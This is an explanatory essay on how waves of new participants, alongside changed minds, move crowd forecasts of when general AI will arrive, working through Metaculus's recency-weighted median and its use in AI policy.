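# How influxes of new participants shift crowd forecasts used in AI policy

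## What is a crowd forecast, and how does it reach AI policy?

A crowd forecast is a single estimate of a future event that a website or research group calculates from many people's predictions. Crowds forecast elections, wars and epidemics, as well as the arrival of powerful AI, for which there is no settled model or long record of past cases. Journalists quote these forecasts, expert witnesses cite them to parliaments, and think tanks include them in reports for governments. They are appealing because they condense thousands of opinions into one number that anyone can look up. That number can change because the forecasters have learned something or because different people are now forecasting.

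A much-quoted crowd forecast about AI comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that grew out of the work of two scientists, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin. Since August 2020 the site has asked its users when somebody will first build, test and announce a "general" AI system. To count as general, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which human judges exchange text, images and audio files with it and try hard to expose it as a machine. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 news article, also mentions requirements for robotic skill, expertise in varied fields and good results on hard intelligence tests.

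The central date on Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 4 April 2030 when the question had 1,499 forecasters. In Metaculus' figures from late October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters, it was June 2033. By late 2026, with about 1,900, it had moved back to 15 April 2030. These figures alone are not enough to work out how much of the movement came from forecasters changing their minds and how much from the roughly 400 who joined.

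### Three ways to get one number

A figure like 15 April 2030 is called an *aggregate*. Metaculus produces it with a *prediction poll*, in which each person states a probability directly (or, for a date, spreads probability over a range of dates) and a formula combines the answers. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site keeps only each person's latest forecast and takes a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. A median is the middle value once the answers are in order, so an answer of 2190 pulls it no further than an answer of 2050. Metaculus calls the result the Community Prediction. Unlike the questions in an opinion poll, these questions eventually have right answers, and each forecaster builds up a track record.

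A *prediction market* has no such formula. Its price combines people's estimates as they buy and sell contracts. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 75 cents as a 75% chance. A trader who thinks the true chance is 85% values the contract at 85 cents, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is 60% sells, which pushes the price down. The price settles when neither side wants to trade any more at that level, so people influence it in proportion to the money they will risk.

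The two methods can give different answers to the same question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a small play-money market that copies the Metaculus question and its criteria. At one reading its expected date was 2036, about six years after the Metaculus figure for late 2026. Part of that gap is probably because an expected date is an average, and a tail of very late dates shifts an average much more than a median.

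A *forecasting tournament* groups many questions together, runs for a fixed period and awards prize money for accuracy. Metaculus combines tournament forecasts as it does those in any other poll, but a tournament gives people an added reason to take part, which sometimes brings in many at once. Metaculus (2025) reported that over 17,000 people registered for a contest with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, more than ten times the previous year's number, and that its launch day broke the site's record for new forecasters.

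### Why averaging works, and when it doesn't

Every forecaster is wrong by some amount, and that amount has two parts. One part is personal: this person is gloomy, that one misread a chart. The other part belongs to everybody, perhaps because they all read the same news. Write *b* for the shared error and *σ* for the typical size of the personal errors. If the personal errors are independent of each other, a plain average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of

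*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

Only the second term, the one for personal errors, shrinks as the crowd grows. Suppose 100 people estimate a date, and their personal errors are typically ten years. Those errors mostly cancel, leaving the average about one year off. But if all 100 also lean five years too late, so does the average, and the same would be true with 10,000 people. (Metaculus uses a median, which makes the algebra messier but doesn't change the conclusion.) Metaculus says in its own account of crowd wisdom that the errors balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

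The usual yardstick for probabilities is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't". Lower is better. If the event happens:

- a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- a forecast of 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36

Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, while the Community Prediction scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. The two forecasts above average 60%, which scores 0.16. That is better than the average of their scores, 0.20, but much worse than the better forecaster's 0.04. With squared errors, the average forecast is mathematically guaranteed to score at least as well as the forecasters do on average. It can beat the best forecaster only if some forecasts are too high and others too low.

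Forecasts about AI have tended to underestimate its progress. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, gave the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights an example in a session published as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He said that in 2022 the best forecasters in the world put a 2.3% chance on an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders put it at 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold in 2025. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.85, close to the worst possible score of 1, and polling more people of the same opinion would not have improved them.

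One question proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly every group had underestimated it. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

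Forecasters also read one another's forecasts. Users of the Metaculus question can attach "key factors" that favor an earlier or later date, and one of the factors in late 2026 was a timelines forecast that the AI Futures Project had updated on 10 November. Taking other forecasts into account is reasonable, but it means that 1,900 forecasters supply fewer than 1,900 independent opinions, perhaps far fewer.

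### New people and changed minds

The *FAQ* uses a small example to explain what happens when people withdraw their forecasts, and the example also isolates the effect of a changing crowd. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. On the second day Cedar joins and says 20%, and the middle value drops to 60%. On the fourth day Bailey withdraws, leaving Alex and Cedar, and the figure drops to 50%. The Community Prediction has fallen 20 points in four days without anyone changing their mind.

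That kind of movement is called a *composition effect*, the part of a shift in the aggregate that comes from a change in who is forecasting. The *updating effect* is the part that comes from existing forecasters changing their minds. If Alex had gone from 80% to 60% after reading some news, and Bailey from 60% to 40%, the aggregate would also have fallen from 70% to 50%, and the chart would have looked much the same.

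Most real shifts are a mixture, and the way to separate them is to calculate the aggregate one extra time, for the original group only:

- updating effect = the original group's aggregate now, minus its aggregate before
- composition effect = everyone's aggregate now, minus the original group's aggregate now

Suppose Alex's forecast drops from 80% to 70%, Bailey's stays at 60%, and Cedar joins at 20%. The median for Alex and Bailey falls from 70% to 65%, an updating effect of −5 points. Adding Cedar lowers the median to 60%, a composition effect of another −5 points. Calculating these effects requires each person's forecasts, so a headline date and a head count aren't enough.

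A composition effect isn't necessarily a mistake, since Cedar may know something that Alex and Bailey don't. The newcomers' reasons for joining matter, and a rapid rise in participation (an *influx*) can have very different causes.

The most ordinary cause of an influx is curiosity. A company releases a startling model, newspapers cover it, and people who have never forecast before open accounts. On Metaculus' easier companion question, about "weakly general" AI, the crowd grew from about 20 people in early 2020 to 747 in 2023, The Decoder reported. These newcomers choose their own answers, but many have just read the same headline, so their errors may well be related.

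In *coordinated entry*, a group joins a question together to move its aggregate forecast. People call this brigading when the group organises on an outside forum or through a campaign. Averaging doesn't protect against it, because the members have agreed beforehand to err in the same direction.

In a market, a single newcomer can shift the price if that person is a *whale*, a trader with far more money than the others. Shifting the price costs least in a *thin market*, which has so little money in it that even a small trade moves the price.

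Lastly, some accounts are automated. One operator can run many bots, and bots built on the same model may share its errors. They aren't necessarily bad forecasters. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Metaculus leaves bots out of its aggregates by default.

### How the number travels

This matters because people who can't see the crowd also use its forecasts, and government bodies have begun to publish them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included aggregate probabilities in its outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season, the first time it had done so, and Metaculus supplied it with regular forecasts from eight professional forecasters. Few uses of crowd forecasts are this easy to trace, and those in AI policy are harder.

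On 17 December 2025 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, what AI would bring over the next ten years and how certain they were. Yampolskiy called prediction markets "the best tool that we have for predicting the future" and said their forecasts for human-level capability ranged from 2027 to 2030, depending on the definition. A few minutes later he urged limits as soon as possible on work towards general superintelligence, "given what prediction markets are telling us". He didn't name a platform, say how many forecasters took part or describe a method, and the follow-up question was about how to stop the technology.

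It is hard to tell which figure he had in mind, and a legislator who wanted to check it would not have known where to look. Seven weeks earlier, the main Metaculus question had a central date of June 2033, with a one-in-four chance of a date after June 2045. He may have been thinking partly of the companion question on weakly general AI, which had a date of September 2027 at one point in 2026, or of another site. (Metaculus isn't a market, though people often call it one.)

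Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) were much more careful in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods written for government readers and published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. They report that the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and they outline the platform's method. They also warn that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of human-level AI, that its participants may lean towards a particular kind of technologist, and that rich actors can manipulate thinly traded markets.

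The report omits the number of forecasters behind both the 2070 and 2033 figures. The question opened only in late August 2020, so the 2070 figure must come from people who joined in its first four months, while the 2033 figure comes from a crowd of about 1,800. Some of that 37-year shift may come from the change in who was forecasting, and readers of the report cannot tell how much. The 2033 figure was also soon out of date. Later in 2026, the Metaculus forecast was November 2030. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that surveys, crowds and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they call these methods independent. That seems too strong, because forecasters borrow freely from one another. Their main advice holds up better. They recommend using forecasts to sketch scenarios to prepare for, not as a date to plan around.

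The Decoder reported in one paragraph that the number of forecasters had grown from 20 to 747 and that the companion question's date had moved from 2050 to 2026. It attributed the earlier date to progress in language models and did not suggest that the more than 700 new forecasters might have contributed.

In *Prediction Laundering*, Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how forecasts lose their caveats, using Polymarket as their case. Over four months they observed the platform and the online groups around it, and held individual sessions with 27 people, who thought aloud while looking at live markets and then reacted to screenshots of large trades and heated comment threads. The title adapts an idea from the philosopher John MacFarlane, in which a cautious person passes on a claim and the listener takes it as settled.

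They argue that the loss on Polymarket begins before anyone trades. A team at the company decides which events will have a contract and rejects any it can't settle cleanly (one participant's example was whether a new iPhone will be "a success"). Once trading starts, the price combines bets made for unrelated reasons. One man said he would bet against his own candidate in an election so that he would at least get a payout if the candidate lost, and on the screen this insurance looks the same as a prediction. The home page also doesn't show who moved the price. Every trade is on a public ledger, but reading it takes outside tools that newcomers don't know about. A participant who did know them said that apparent agreement among many people sometimes turns out to be "just one guy with a massive wallet". During settlement, people argue over ambiguous outcomes in chat groups, proposing a result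 takes a $750 bond, and holders of a particular digital token vote on disputes, but the page afterwards shows only a yes or no.

Interviews like these can show that a price leaves out information, but not how often or by how much it misleads, and Rohanifar and colleagues acknowledge choosing depth over numbers. Ten of the 27 interviewees had advanced training in computing, economics or data analysis, which makes the group more expert than the people who see these prices in the news. None of the examples concerns AI. The researchers inferred the final step of their argument, that newsrooms and officials take the percentage as fact, without tracking any price beyond the platform.

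The Westminster hearing is one example of that step, where a range of dates was presented with no accompanying information. Rohanifar and colleagues want market platforms to flag on their main page when a few large wallets are responsible for a price. Polls already have a rough equivalent, since Metaculus displays the number of forecasters beside the date, and anyone who copies the date could copy that number too.

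## How many newcomers does it take to move a polled forecast?

Metaculus shows the number of forecasters beside each forecast, but that number alone is a poor guide to how easily the forecast will move, because much depends on the rule that combines the answers. If 284 people have already answered, it takes 284 newcomers to push a plain median above the highest existing answer. Under the rule that Metaculus uses on yes-or-no questions, 23 newcomers can be enough.

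Suppose a yes-or-no question has 284 forecasters, whose answers run evenly from 10% to 50%. Then 70 people join and all say 60%. If none of the original forecasters change their answers, any movement in the aggregate comes entirely from the newcomers. The forecasts in this example are invented, but the head counts come from a Metaculus question about general AI, whose crowd grew from 284 to 354 in 2022.

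### Means, medians and odds

The mean is the easiest rule to work out. If newcomers make up a share *ε* of the enlarged crowd and all answer *x*, the mean moves from *m* to

(1 − *ε*)*m* + *εx*

Here *ε* is 70/354, or about 20%, so the mean rises from 30% to about 36%. Each answer shifts the mean in proportion to its distance from the average of the others. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so even if all 70 newcomers had said 100%, the mean would have risen only to 44%. Dates have no such limit, so if 284 people gave dates averaging 2050 and one more person answered with the year 30,000, the average would be almost a century later.

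The median of 354 answers lies between the 177th and the 178th. All the newcomers are at the top of the ranking, so the middle answer still belongs to one of the original forecasters, about 62% of the way up their old ranking, and the median is about 35%. In general, newcomers who all answer above the original crowd move the median to the point that has this fraction of the original crowd below it:

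1 / (2(1 − *ε*))

If newcomers make up a share *ε* of the crowd and all answer higher than the original participants, the median rises to the 62nd percentile of the original answers when *ε* is 20%, and to the highest original answer when *ε* is one half. Above one half, the newcomers can put the median wherever they like. Statisticians call this limit the *breakdown point*, the share of hostile answers that can move an aggregate anywhere. It is one half for a median and effectively zero for an average of dates, because one absurd answer can move an average any distance.

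Even though the median's breakdown point is one half, a smaller group can still move it. How far it moves depends on how tightly the original answers cluster around the middle. If the 284 original answers had been spread evenly between 28% and 32%, the 70 newcomers would have moved the median by only half a point. If the original crowd had been polarised, with half answering 10% and half answering 50%, the median would have been the midpoint, 30%, and a single newcomer answering 50% or more would have moved it to 50%.

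Resistance to outliers is also a drawback, because the outliers are sometimes right. *Metaculus and medians*, an online essay, objects that a median hides the upper tails and the outlying forecasters who would double down on their predictions, which makes the numbers hard to interpret. Its author wants users to think directly about expected values. One reader replied that an expected value would be silly for some questions, such as Metaculus's question about weakly general AI.

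Some researchers prefer a third rule, the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 60% means odds of 1.5. The rule multiplies everyone's odds, takes the *N*th root for *N* people and converts the result back into a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same answer. In the example, the aggregate starts at 28% and the newcomers raise it to 34%.

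The geometric mean of odds is appealing because it gives proper weight to confident answers. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, but a mean of probabilities treats it as one point. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, an analysis of 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, found a Brier score of 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.121 for the median, both weighted by recency. But the rule is easy to abuse. If the 70 newcomers say 99.9% instead of 60%, the geometric mean of odds rises to 65%, while the mean rises to 44% and the median stays at 35%. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds and would take the whole aggregate to 100%, so a site using this rule would need to cap the answers.

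### The rule Metaculus uses

Metaculus numbers people's latest forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest (*N*) and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^(√*n*). The weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast to the highest, reach half their total.

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their dates. A forecast loses weight only when other people make or renew theirs. This happens quickly on a busy question, but on a quiet one the heaviest forecast may be a year old. With 354 forecasters, the oldest forecast has about one 55-millionth of the newest one's weight, and a forecast 38 places back from the newest has about a third.

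Metaculus says that about √*N* people need to forecast or update to substantially change the result on a question with *N* forecasters. To see why, start with the total weight, which an integral approximates well:

e^(√1) + e^(√2) + … + e^(√*N*) ≈ ∫ e^(√*x*) d*x*, from 0 to *N*

Substituting *u* = √*x* turns this into the integral of 2*u*e^*u*, which equals 2(√*N* − 1)e^(√*N*) + 2. The final 2 is too small to matter.

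Now take away the newest *m* forecasts. The rest have a total weight given by the same formula, with *N* − *m* in place of *N*. When *m* is small compared with *N*, √(*N* − *m*) is close to √*N* − *m*/(2√*N*). So if *m* is *c* times √*N*, the exponent falls by *c*/2, and the older forecasts are left with a fraction of about e^(−*c*/2) of the total weight. The newest *c*√*N* forecasts therefore hold about

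1 − e^(−*c*/2)

In large crowds, the newest forecasts have 39% of the weight for *c* = 1 and half for *c* = 1.4. Their share is slightly higher in smaller crowds. With 354 forecasters, for example, the newest 19 forecasts have about 42% of the weight.

For the 70 newcomers, the exact share matters more than the approximation. The original 284 forecasters hold

(√284 − 1)e^(√284) / ((√354 − 1)e^(√354)) ≈ 0.125

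of the total, so the newcomers hold about 87%. That is well over half, and the Community Prediction goes from 30% to 60%. A fifth of the people have set the number exactly where they wanted it.

Fewer than 70 newcomers can move the forecast. Seventeen newcomers (about the square root of 284) saying 60% would hold 41% of the weight. Substituting that share for *ε* in the earlier formula for the median gives a Community Prediction of 44%, assuming that the original forecasters' answers are unrelated to when they gave them. With 22 newcomers, the prediction is just over 49%. A 23rd gives the group more than half the weight, and the prediction jumps to 60% because nobody has answered between 50% and 60%.

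| Rule | 284 forecasters | 70 join at 60% | 70 join at 99.9% | Newcomers at 60% needed to lift it above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 36% | 44% | 569 |
| Plain median | 30% | 35% | 35% | 284 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 28% | 34% | 65% | 645 |
| Metaculus's weighted median | 30% | 60% | 99.9% | 23 |

The weighted median still has a breakdown point of one half, but that means half of the weight, which a few people can hold. Newcomers who agree with each other can take control of the median with 6 people in a crowd of 20, 23 in a crowd of 284, and 60 in a crowd of 1,900, or 23%, 7% and 3% of the enlarged crowds. Moving a larger crowd's median takes more newcomers but a smaller share of the crowd, so a large head count is less reassuring than it looks.

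### When the original forecasters come back

All of that assumed that nobody from the original crowd returned. In practice, the news that attracts newcomers also brings back some of the regulars. They may change their forecasts or *reaffirm* them, which on Metaculus means submitting the same value again. Either way, their forecasts rejoin the most recent ones, which get the most weight.

If all 284 reaffirm while the 70 are joining, and old and new forecasts arrive in random order, the newcomers hold about 20% of the weight, the same as their share of the people. The Community Prediction is then about 35%, as with a plain median. That figure would vary by about three points depending on who forecast last.

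Partial returns give results in between:

- If 142 of the original forecasters reaffirm, the Community Prediction is about 40%.
- If 70 do, one for each newcomer, it is just under 50%.

In the first of these cases, the 142 forecasters who stay away have well under a thousandth of the weight between them. On a busy question, the forecast depends mostly on the newcomers and the regulars who take part in the same period.

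The original forecasters can also push the figure back down by reaffirming their forecasts. If about 20 of them do so after all 70 newcomers have joined, it falls from 60% to 50%, and if 40 do, it falls to 38%. So a much smaller number of regulars can undo a one-off wave of newcomers, provided they notice it and bother to reaffirm.

If the regulars change their minds too, the total shift is the sum of the updating effect and the composition effect. Suppose the same news persuades all 284 regulars to raise their forecasts by ten points, to between 20% and 60%, and their updates arrive mixed in with the newcomers' forecasts. The regulars' median is now 40%, an updating effect of +10 points. The aggregate for everyone is about 45%, so the composition effect is another +5. If the regulars had submitted no updates, the composition effect would have been +30.

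### Forecasts that expire

By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. Forecasters can change that percentage in their settings, and they get a reminder by email before the withdrawal. The old forecast still counts towards their score for the time it stood, but they earn no points after the withdrawal until they forecast again.

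For a question open for a year, 10% is about five weeks. For one open for 30 years, it is three years, so this safeguard against old forecasts works slowest on the long-range questions that matter most for AI policy.

Withdrawal shrinks the crowd, which makes it easier to move. If half of the 284 forecasts had expired before the newcomers arrived, 16 newcomers would have been enough to hold half the weight, instead of 23. Newcomers who came once out of curiosity and ignore the reminder later drop out of the aggregate too. On a short question, their departure could bring the forecast back down within weeks, and on a chart it would look as though forecasters had come to think the event less likely.

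### Questions about dates

A question such as "when will somebody build a general AI system?" needs a different method, because each person submits a whole probability distribution over dates. Metaculus explained in its write-up of a 2026 tournament that it takes a median on yes-or-no questions but averages the distributions on numeric ones, and that the Community Prediction does the same with recency weights added. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), a study that used Metaculus forecasts of the 2022 epidemic, gives the formula:

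*f*(*x*) = *π*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *π*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *π*_M *f*_M(*x*)

Here *f*₁ is the first person's distribution, *π*₁ is that person's weight, and the weights for all *M* people add up to 1. In the mpox study, everyone had the same weight. The headline date is the median of the combined distribution, with half the probability before it and half after.

Suppose the 284 people together spread their probability evenly from 2030 to 2070, centered on 2050, and each of the 70 newcomers spreads theirs evenly from 2028 to 2038, centered on 2033. With equal weights, the headline date moves to 2045. With Metaculus's recency weights, it moves to 2033, and seventeen newcomers would be enough to move it to 2037.

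Averaging distributions gives no real protection against a rush of recent forecasts, but it makes the headline date move gradually. The date doesn't jump when the newcomers pass half the weight, and it stays in 2036 as their number goes from 22 to 23, because some of the combined probability lies on every date between the two groups' forecasts.

A newcomer's confidence also affects how far they move the headline date. When their weight is small, their pull depends on how much of their probability falls before the current headline date. If that date is 2050, somebody who thinks there is a 70% chance that general AI will arrive sooner pulls it earlier only two-fifths as hard as somebody who is sure. On a yes-or-no question, the weighted median uses one number from each person, so it can't reflect how unsure they are about that number in the same way.

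A minority can also shift the early end of the range a long way. With equal weights, the 70 newcomers move the forecast date for a one-in-four chance of general AI from 2040 to 2035. Planners concerned about early arrival may look at that date more than the central one.

### Why give recent forecasts more weight?

The case for recency weighting is that people forget about their forecasts. Someone who said 20% in March and hasn't visited since may well disagree with that number by September, but a plain median counts it as much as a forecast made that day. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) described a group who were especially likely to leave old forecasts in place. The points system that Metaculus then used rewarded forecasting on as many questions as possible. One of the paper's authors, himself a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought that mindlessly copying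 the community median could get somebody into the top 100 within a few months. The paper noted that people lazy enough to do that also seldom update. Metaculus has since replaced the points system, though it still calculates the old points.

In *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023) expect forecasts to improve as the event gets closer and relevant information builds up. They weigh this against the need for a large enough crowd, because discounting older forecasts reduces how much people's errors can cancel out.

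The cost in crowd size is easy to calculate. When people's personal errors are independent, a weighted average has as much random error as an equal-weight average of

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

people. For the Metaculus weights this is roughly 4√*N*. A crowd of 354 is therefore worth about 70 people, and a crowd of 1,900 about 170. That is plenty for smoothing out personal errors, so on a well-attended question the loss of accuracy is small. The loss of stability is larger, because those 170 people's worth of influence belongs mainly to whoever came last.

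Tests of whether this trade-off is worth making have given mixed results. In the analysis of 899 Metaculus questions, the best method averaged the logarithms of the odds and then pushed the result further away from a baseline of 36%. Adding recency weights improved its Brier score substantially, from 0.120 to 0.106. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) was less encouraging about simple recency rules. It compared several on 650 Metaculus questions, at an early, a middle and a late point in each question's life. The plain median and a rule that kept only the newest 20% of forecasts both scored 0.143, while a rule that reduced the weight by 10% with each step back from the newest forecast scored 0.151.

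That last rule discounts older forecasts much more steeply than Metaculus's does. Its newest seven forecasts hold more than half the weight, however big the crowd is, so a poor score for it is weak evidence against Metaculus's weights of e^(√*n*), which Hassoun and colleagues didn't test. Their questions were also open for only 145 days on average, and nobody can run the same comparison on forecasts of when general AI will arrive until it arrives. It seems clear that a forecast last updated in 2021 shouldn't count as much as a current one, given how much AI has changed, but it is much less clear how steeply to discount it.

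The deeper problem is that recency weights don't distinguish returning forecasters from newcomers. Suppose strong evidence appears and 70 of the original 284 forecasters return to predict 60%, while the other 214 are away. A plain median would reach only about 36%. Metaculus's rule would move to 60%, which is what a reader would want if the evidence is as strong as those 70 think. But the weighting that lets the aggregate reflect news quickly also lets 70 newcomers determine it. Weights based on track records, another common proposal, would at least separate the two groups.

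A more sophisticated rule for detecting news doesn't remove the difficulty. Hassoun and colleagues' method, which scored 0.137 and beat all the others, detects when the distribution of forecasts changed and gives most of the weight to forecasts made since then. They attribute such changes mainly to new information. But the distribution would also change sharply if 70 people all said 60% after 284 had said 50% or less, and the method would probably discount the original crowd heavily. It couldn't check whether the recent forecasts came from new people, because the researchers' data didn't identify who made each forecast.

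## Did newcomers cause the jumps in AGI date forecasts?

The crowd that grew from 284 forecasters to 354 was real. In April 2022, within days of the release of several AI papers, its forecast date for the first general AI system (often called AGI, for artificial general intelligence) moved up by about six years, to 2036. Someone posted the news on an online forum and called it a massive update. They guessed that the papers had caused it and urged faster work on AI safety.

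Several people replied with doubts. One had noticed that 60 forecasters had joined in the previous few days, an increase of about a fifth, and suspected that alarmed posts and a popular blog had sent them. This commenter couldn't tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully about the papers or had panicked and followed the crowd, especially since no money was at stake and people like to show their allegiances on this subject. Another noted that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 over a month, and said that either the regulars had moved their dates earlier or new people with earlier dates had joined. Nobody in the discussion had the data to tell which.

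Commenters read the forecast AGI date off the Metaculus chart as 2032 in both August and November 2020, and as 2047 in October 2021. Even after the large update of April 2022, the crowd's date was later than it had been 18 months before. One commenter wondered whether the date had moved later in 2021 because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4, then moved earlier again because people saw PaLM, a large language model from Google, as its equivalent. In that case, regular forecasters would have been responding to news, but a changing crowd could have produced the same rise and fall.

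In a separate discussion, someone reported that when the question had 298 forecasters, the date had moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week, on slightly fewer than 18 new forecasts. If this was the same month, as the number of forecasters suggests, more than half of the drop came before 56 of the 70 newcomers had joined. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that a large influx of newcomers pulled the date down, but it is weak evidence because the newest 18 of 298 forecasts hold about 43% of the weight.

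A rough calculation shows how little the public figures settle. At the time of the 298 count, the crowd put a 30% chance on general AI by 2030 and 50% by 2039, which is a bit more than two points of probability a year. Going by that slope, a crowd with a central date of 2042 would have put about 37% on 2036 or earlier. That figure had to reach 50% for 2036 to become the new central date. Suppose none of the regulars changed their minds, so that the newcomers had to supply the whole difference. What they needed to believe then depends on how many regulars came back to reaffirm their forecasts:

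- If none did, the newcomers held 87% of the weight, and they only had to put a 52% chance on general AI by 2036.
- If one regular came back for each newcomer, the newcomers held about half the weight and needed to put the chance at 63%.
- If all 284 came back, the newcomers held 20% of the weight and needed 102%, which is impossible.

So the newcomers could have caused the entire drop with ordinary opinions, or they might not have caused all of it even if every one of them was certain.

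### Splitting the shift

Metaculus could settle whether newcomers caused the jumps, because it has a dated record of each person's forecasts. It could choose a cut-off date, such as the day before the first of the papers came out, and run its usual formula for each later day using only the people who had forecast by then.

Subtraction then gives the updating and composition effects, but the answer depends on choices that a reader should know about. Suppose five regulars forecast 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050 and 2060, and the site reports the plain median, 2045. After some news, the three with the earliest dates change them to 2033, 2036 and 2044, while the other two don't return. Two newcomers forecast 2030 and 2032. The median of all seven forecasts is now 2036, nine years earlier.

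| Order of calculation | Updating effect | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change the regulars' dates, then add the newcomers | 1 year (2045 to 2044) | 8 years (2044 to 2036) |
| Add the newcomers, then change the regulars' dates | 4 years (2040 to 2036) | 5 years (2045 to 2040) |

Both rows are correct. How far a new answer moves the median depends on where the other answers lie, so whichever change is applied second acts on a different set of answers. It is sensible to publish both rows, or their average, and to distrust any single split given without the order.

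Another problem is that the calculation assumes the two regulars who stayed away still agree with their old dates, when they may have forgotten about the question. An alternative is to use only people who forecast both before and after the news. The median for the three regulars who came back moved from 2040 to 2036. But they may have come back because the news impressed them, so this method probably overstates how much a typical regular's forecast changed.

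Recency weighting can also shift the regulars' aggregate when nobody has joined or changed their mind. If regulars with early dates resubmit the same dates, their weight goes up and the aggregate moves earlier. Repeating the calculation with equal weights would reveal this.

Comparing the newcomers with the regulars who returned in the same week would be at least as useful. If both groups gave roughly the same dates, the newcomers were probably a fair guide to what the absent regulars would have said, and even a large composition effect would be harmless. If the newcomers' dates were ten years earlier than those of regulars who had read the same papers, the published date mostly reflected who took part.

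Nobody, including Metaculus, seems to have published this kind of split for the AGI question. Outsiders would struggle to do it because Metaculus's research data doesn't always identify who made each forecast.

### The date since 2020

| When | Central date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | not known |
| October 2021 | 2047 | not known |
| Spring 2022, before the drop | 2042 or 2043 | 284 |
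| During the drop | 2039 | 298 |
| After the drop | 2036 | 354 |
| Undated, before late 2025 | April 2030 | 1,499 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | not known |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | about 1,800 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | not known |
| February 2026 | 2033 | nearly 2,000 |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | about 1,900 |

Sources give different starting values for the series. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers organisation that focuses on AI risk, puts the median at 50 years away in 2020, which matches the figure of about 2070 in RAND's review. The forum commenters in 2022 gave 2032 for two separate months of 2020. These figures could both be right for different weeks, because a few people can move the median of a small new crowd by decades. If the forecast started at 2070, it has come forward by 40 years, but if it started at 2032,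 it moved out to 2047 and then returned to roughly where it began.

After April 2022 the forecast date kept getting earlier, through the release of ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. In one online discussion, somebody fitted a straight line to the whole history and found that the forecast was dropping by 5.5 years per calendar year, a trend that would have brought the predicted date to the present in October 2025. A line fitted only to the data from 2022 onwards dropped by 16 years per year and reached the present at Halloween 2023. Others in the discussion thought the series looked more like a single steep fall in early 2022 followed by a flat, noisy stretch. A burst of newcomers or a burst of news would explain such a sudden fall equally well.

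At most 354 of the 1,499 people behind the April 2030 date had joined by April 2022, so at least three-quarters joined later. With so many newcomers, we can't tell from the public figures for 2022 to 2024 how much anyone changed their mind.

Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI had a similar boom. After GPT-4, The Decoder reported a forecast date of January 2026, which has since passed. One reading of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave December 2026 with 1,554 forecasters, and by the time it had 1,663, the date was May 2027. The missed date doesn't show that the crowd of 2023 was foolish, because a median leaves half the probability on later dates. Forecasts can also move later because time passes, without any new participants or discoveries. When the forecast date was December 2026, the crowd put a quarter of its probability before 10 September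 2025. Once that day had passed without a qualifying system, a forecaster who removed that quarter and scaled up the rest in proportion would have moved to around early 2028. The actual shift was smaller, so some forecasters probably became a little more optimistic about AI while their dates got later.

The date on the main question also moved later during 2025, from July 2031 to November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026). The article attributes the shift to disappointment with new "reasoning" models, which companies trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. People had hoped these models would also get better at messy tasks such as booking a flight, but they mostly didn't. The article also attributes more than two-thirds of the models' improvement to longer thinking time, which is expensive to keep extending.

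Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who made this argument, wasn't confident in it even then, and he later took part of it back. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) explains that an analysis by the research group Redwood Research found that the cost of getting AI to complete a task had stayed at around 3% of the cost of a human, even as the tasks got bigger. People can update in good faith on an argument that doesn't hold up, so a shift caused by forecasters changing their minds isn't automatically better justified than one caused by a change in who is forecasting.

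In 2026 the forecast date came back by about three years while the number of forecasters hardly changed. Newcomers could still have caused the shift. The newest 100 forecasts in a crowd of 1,900 hold about 70% of the weight, so 100 newcomers could have been enough if the regulars had not updated their forecasts. To find out whether the regulars did, we have to look at people whose forecasts we can follow by name.

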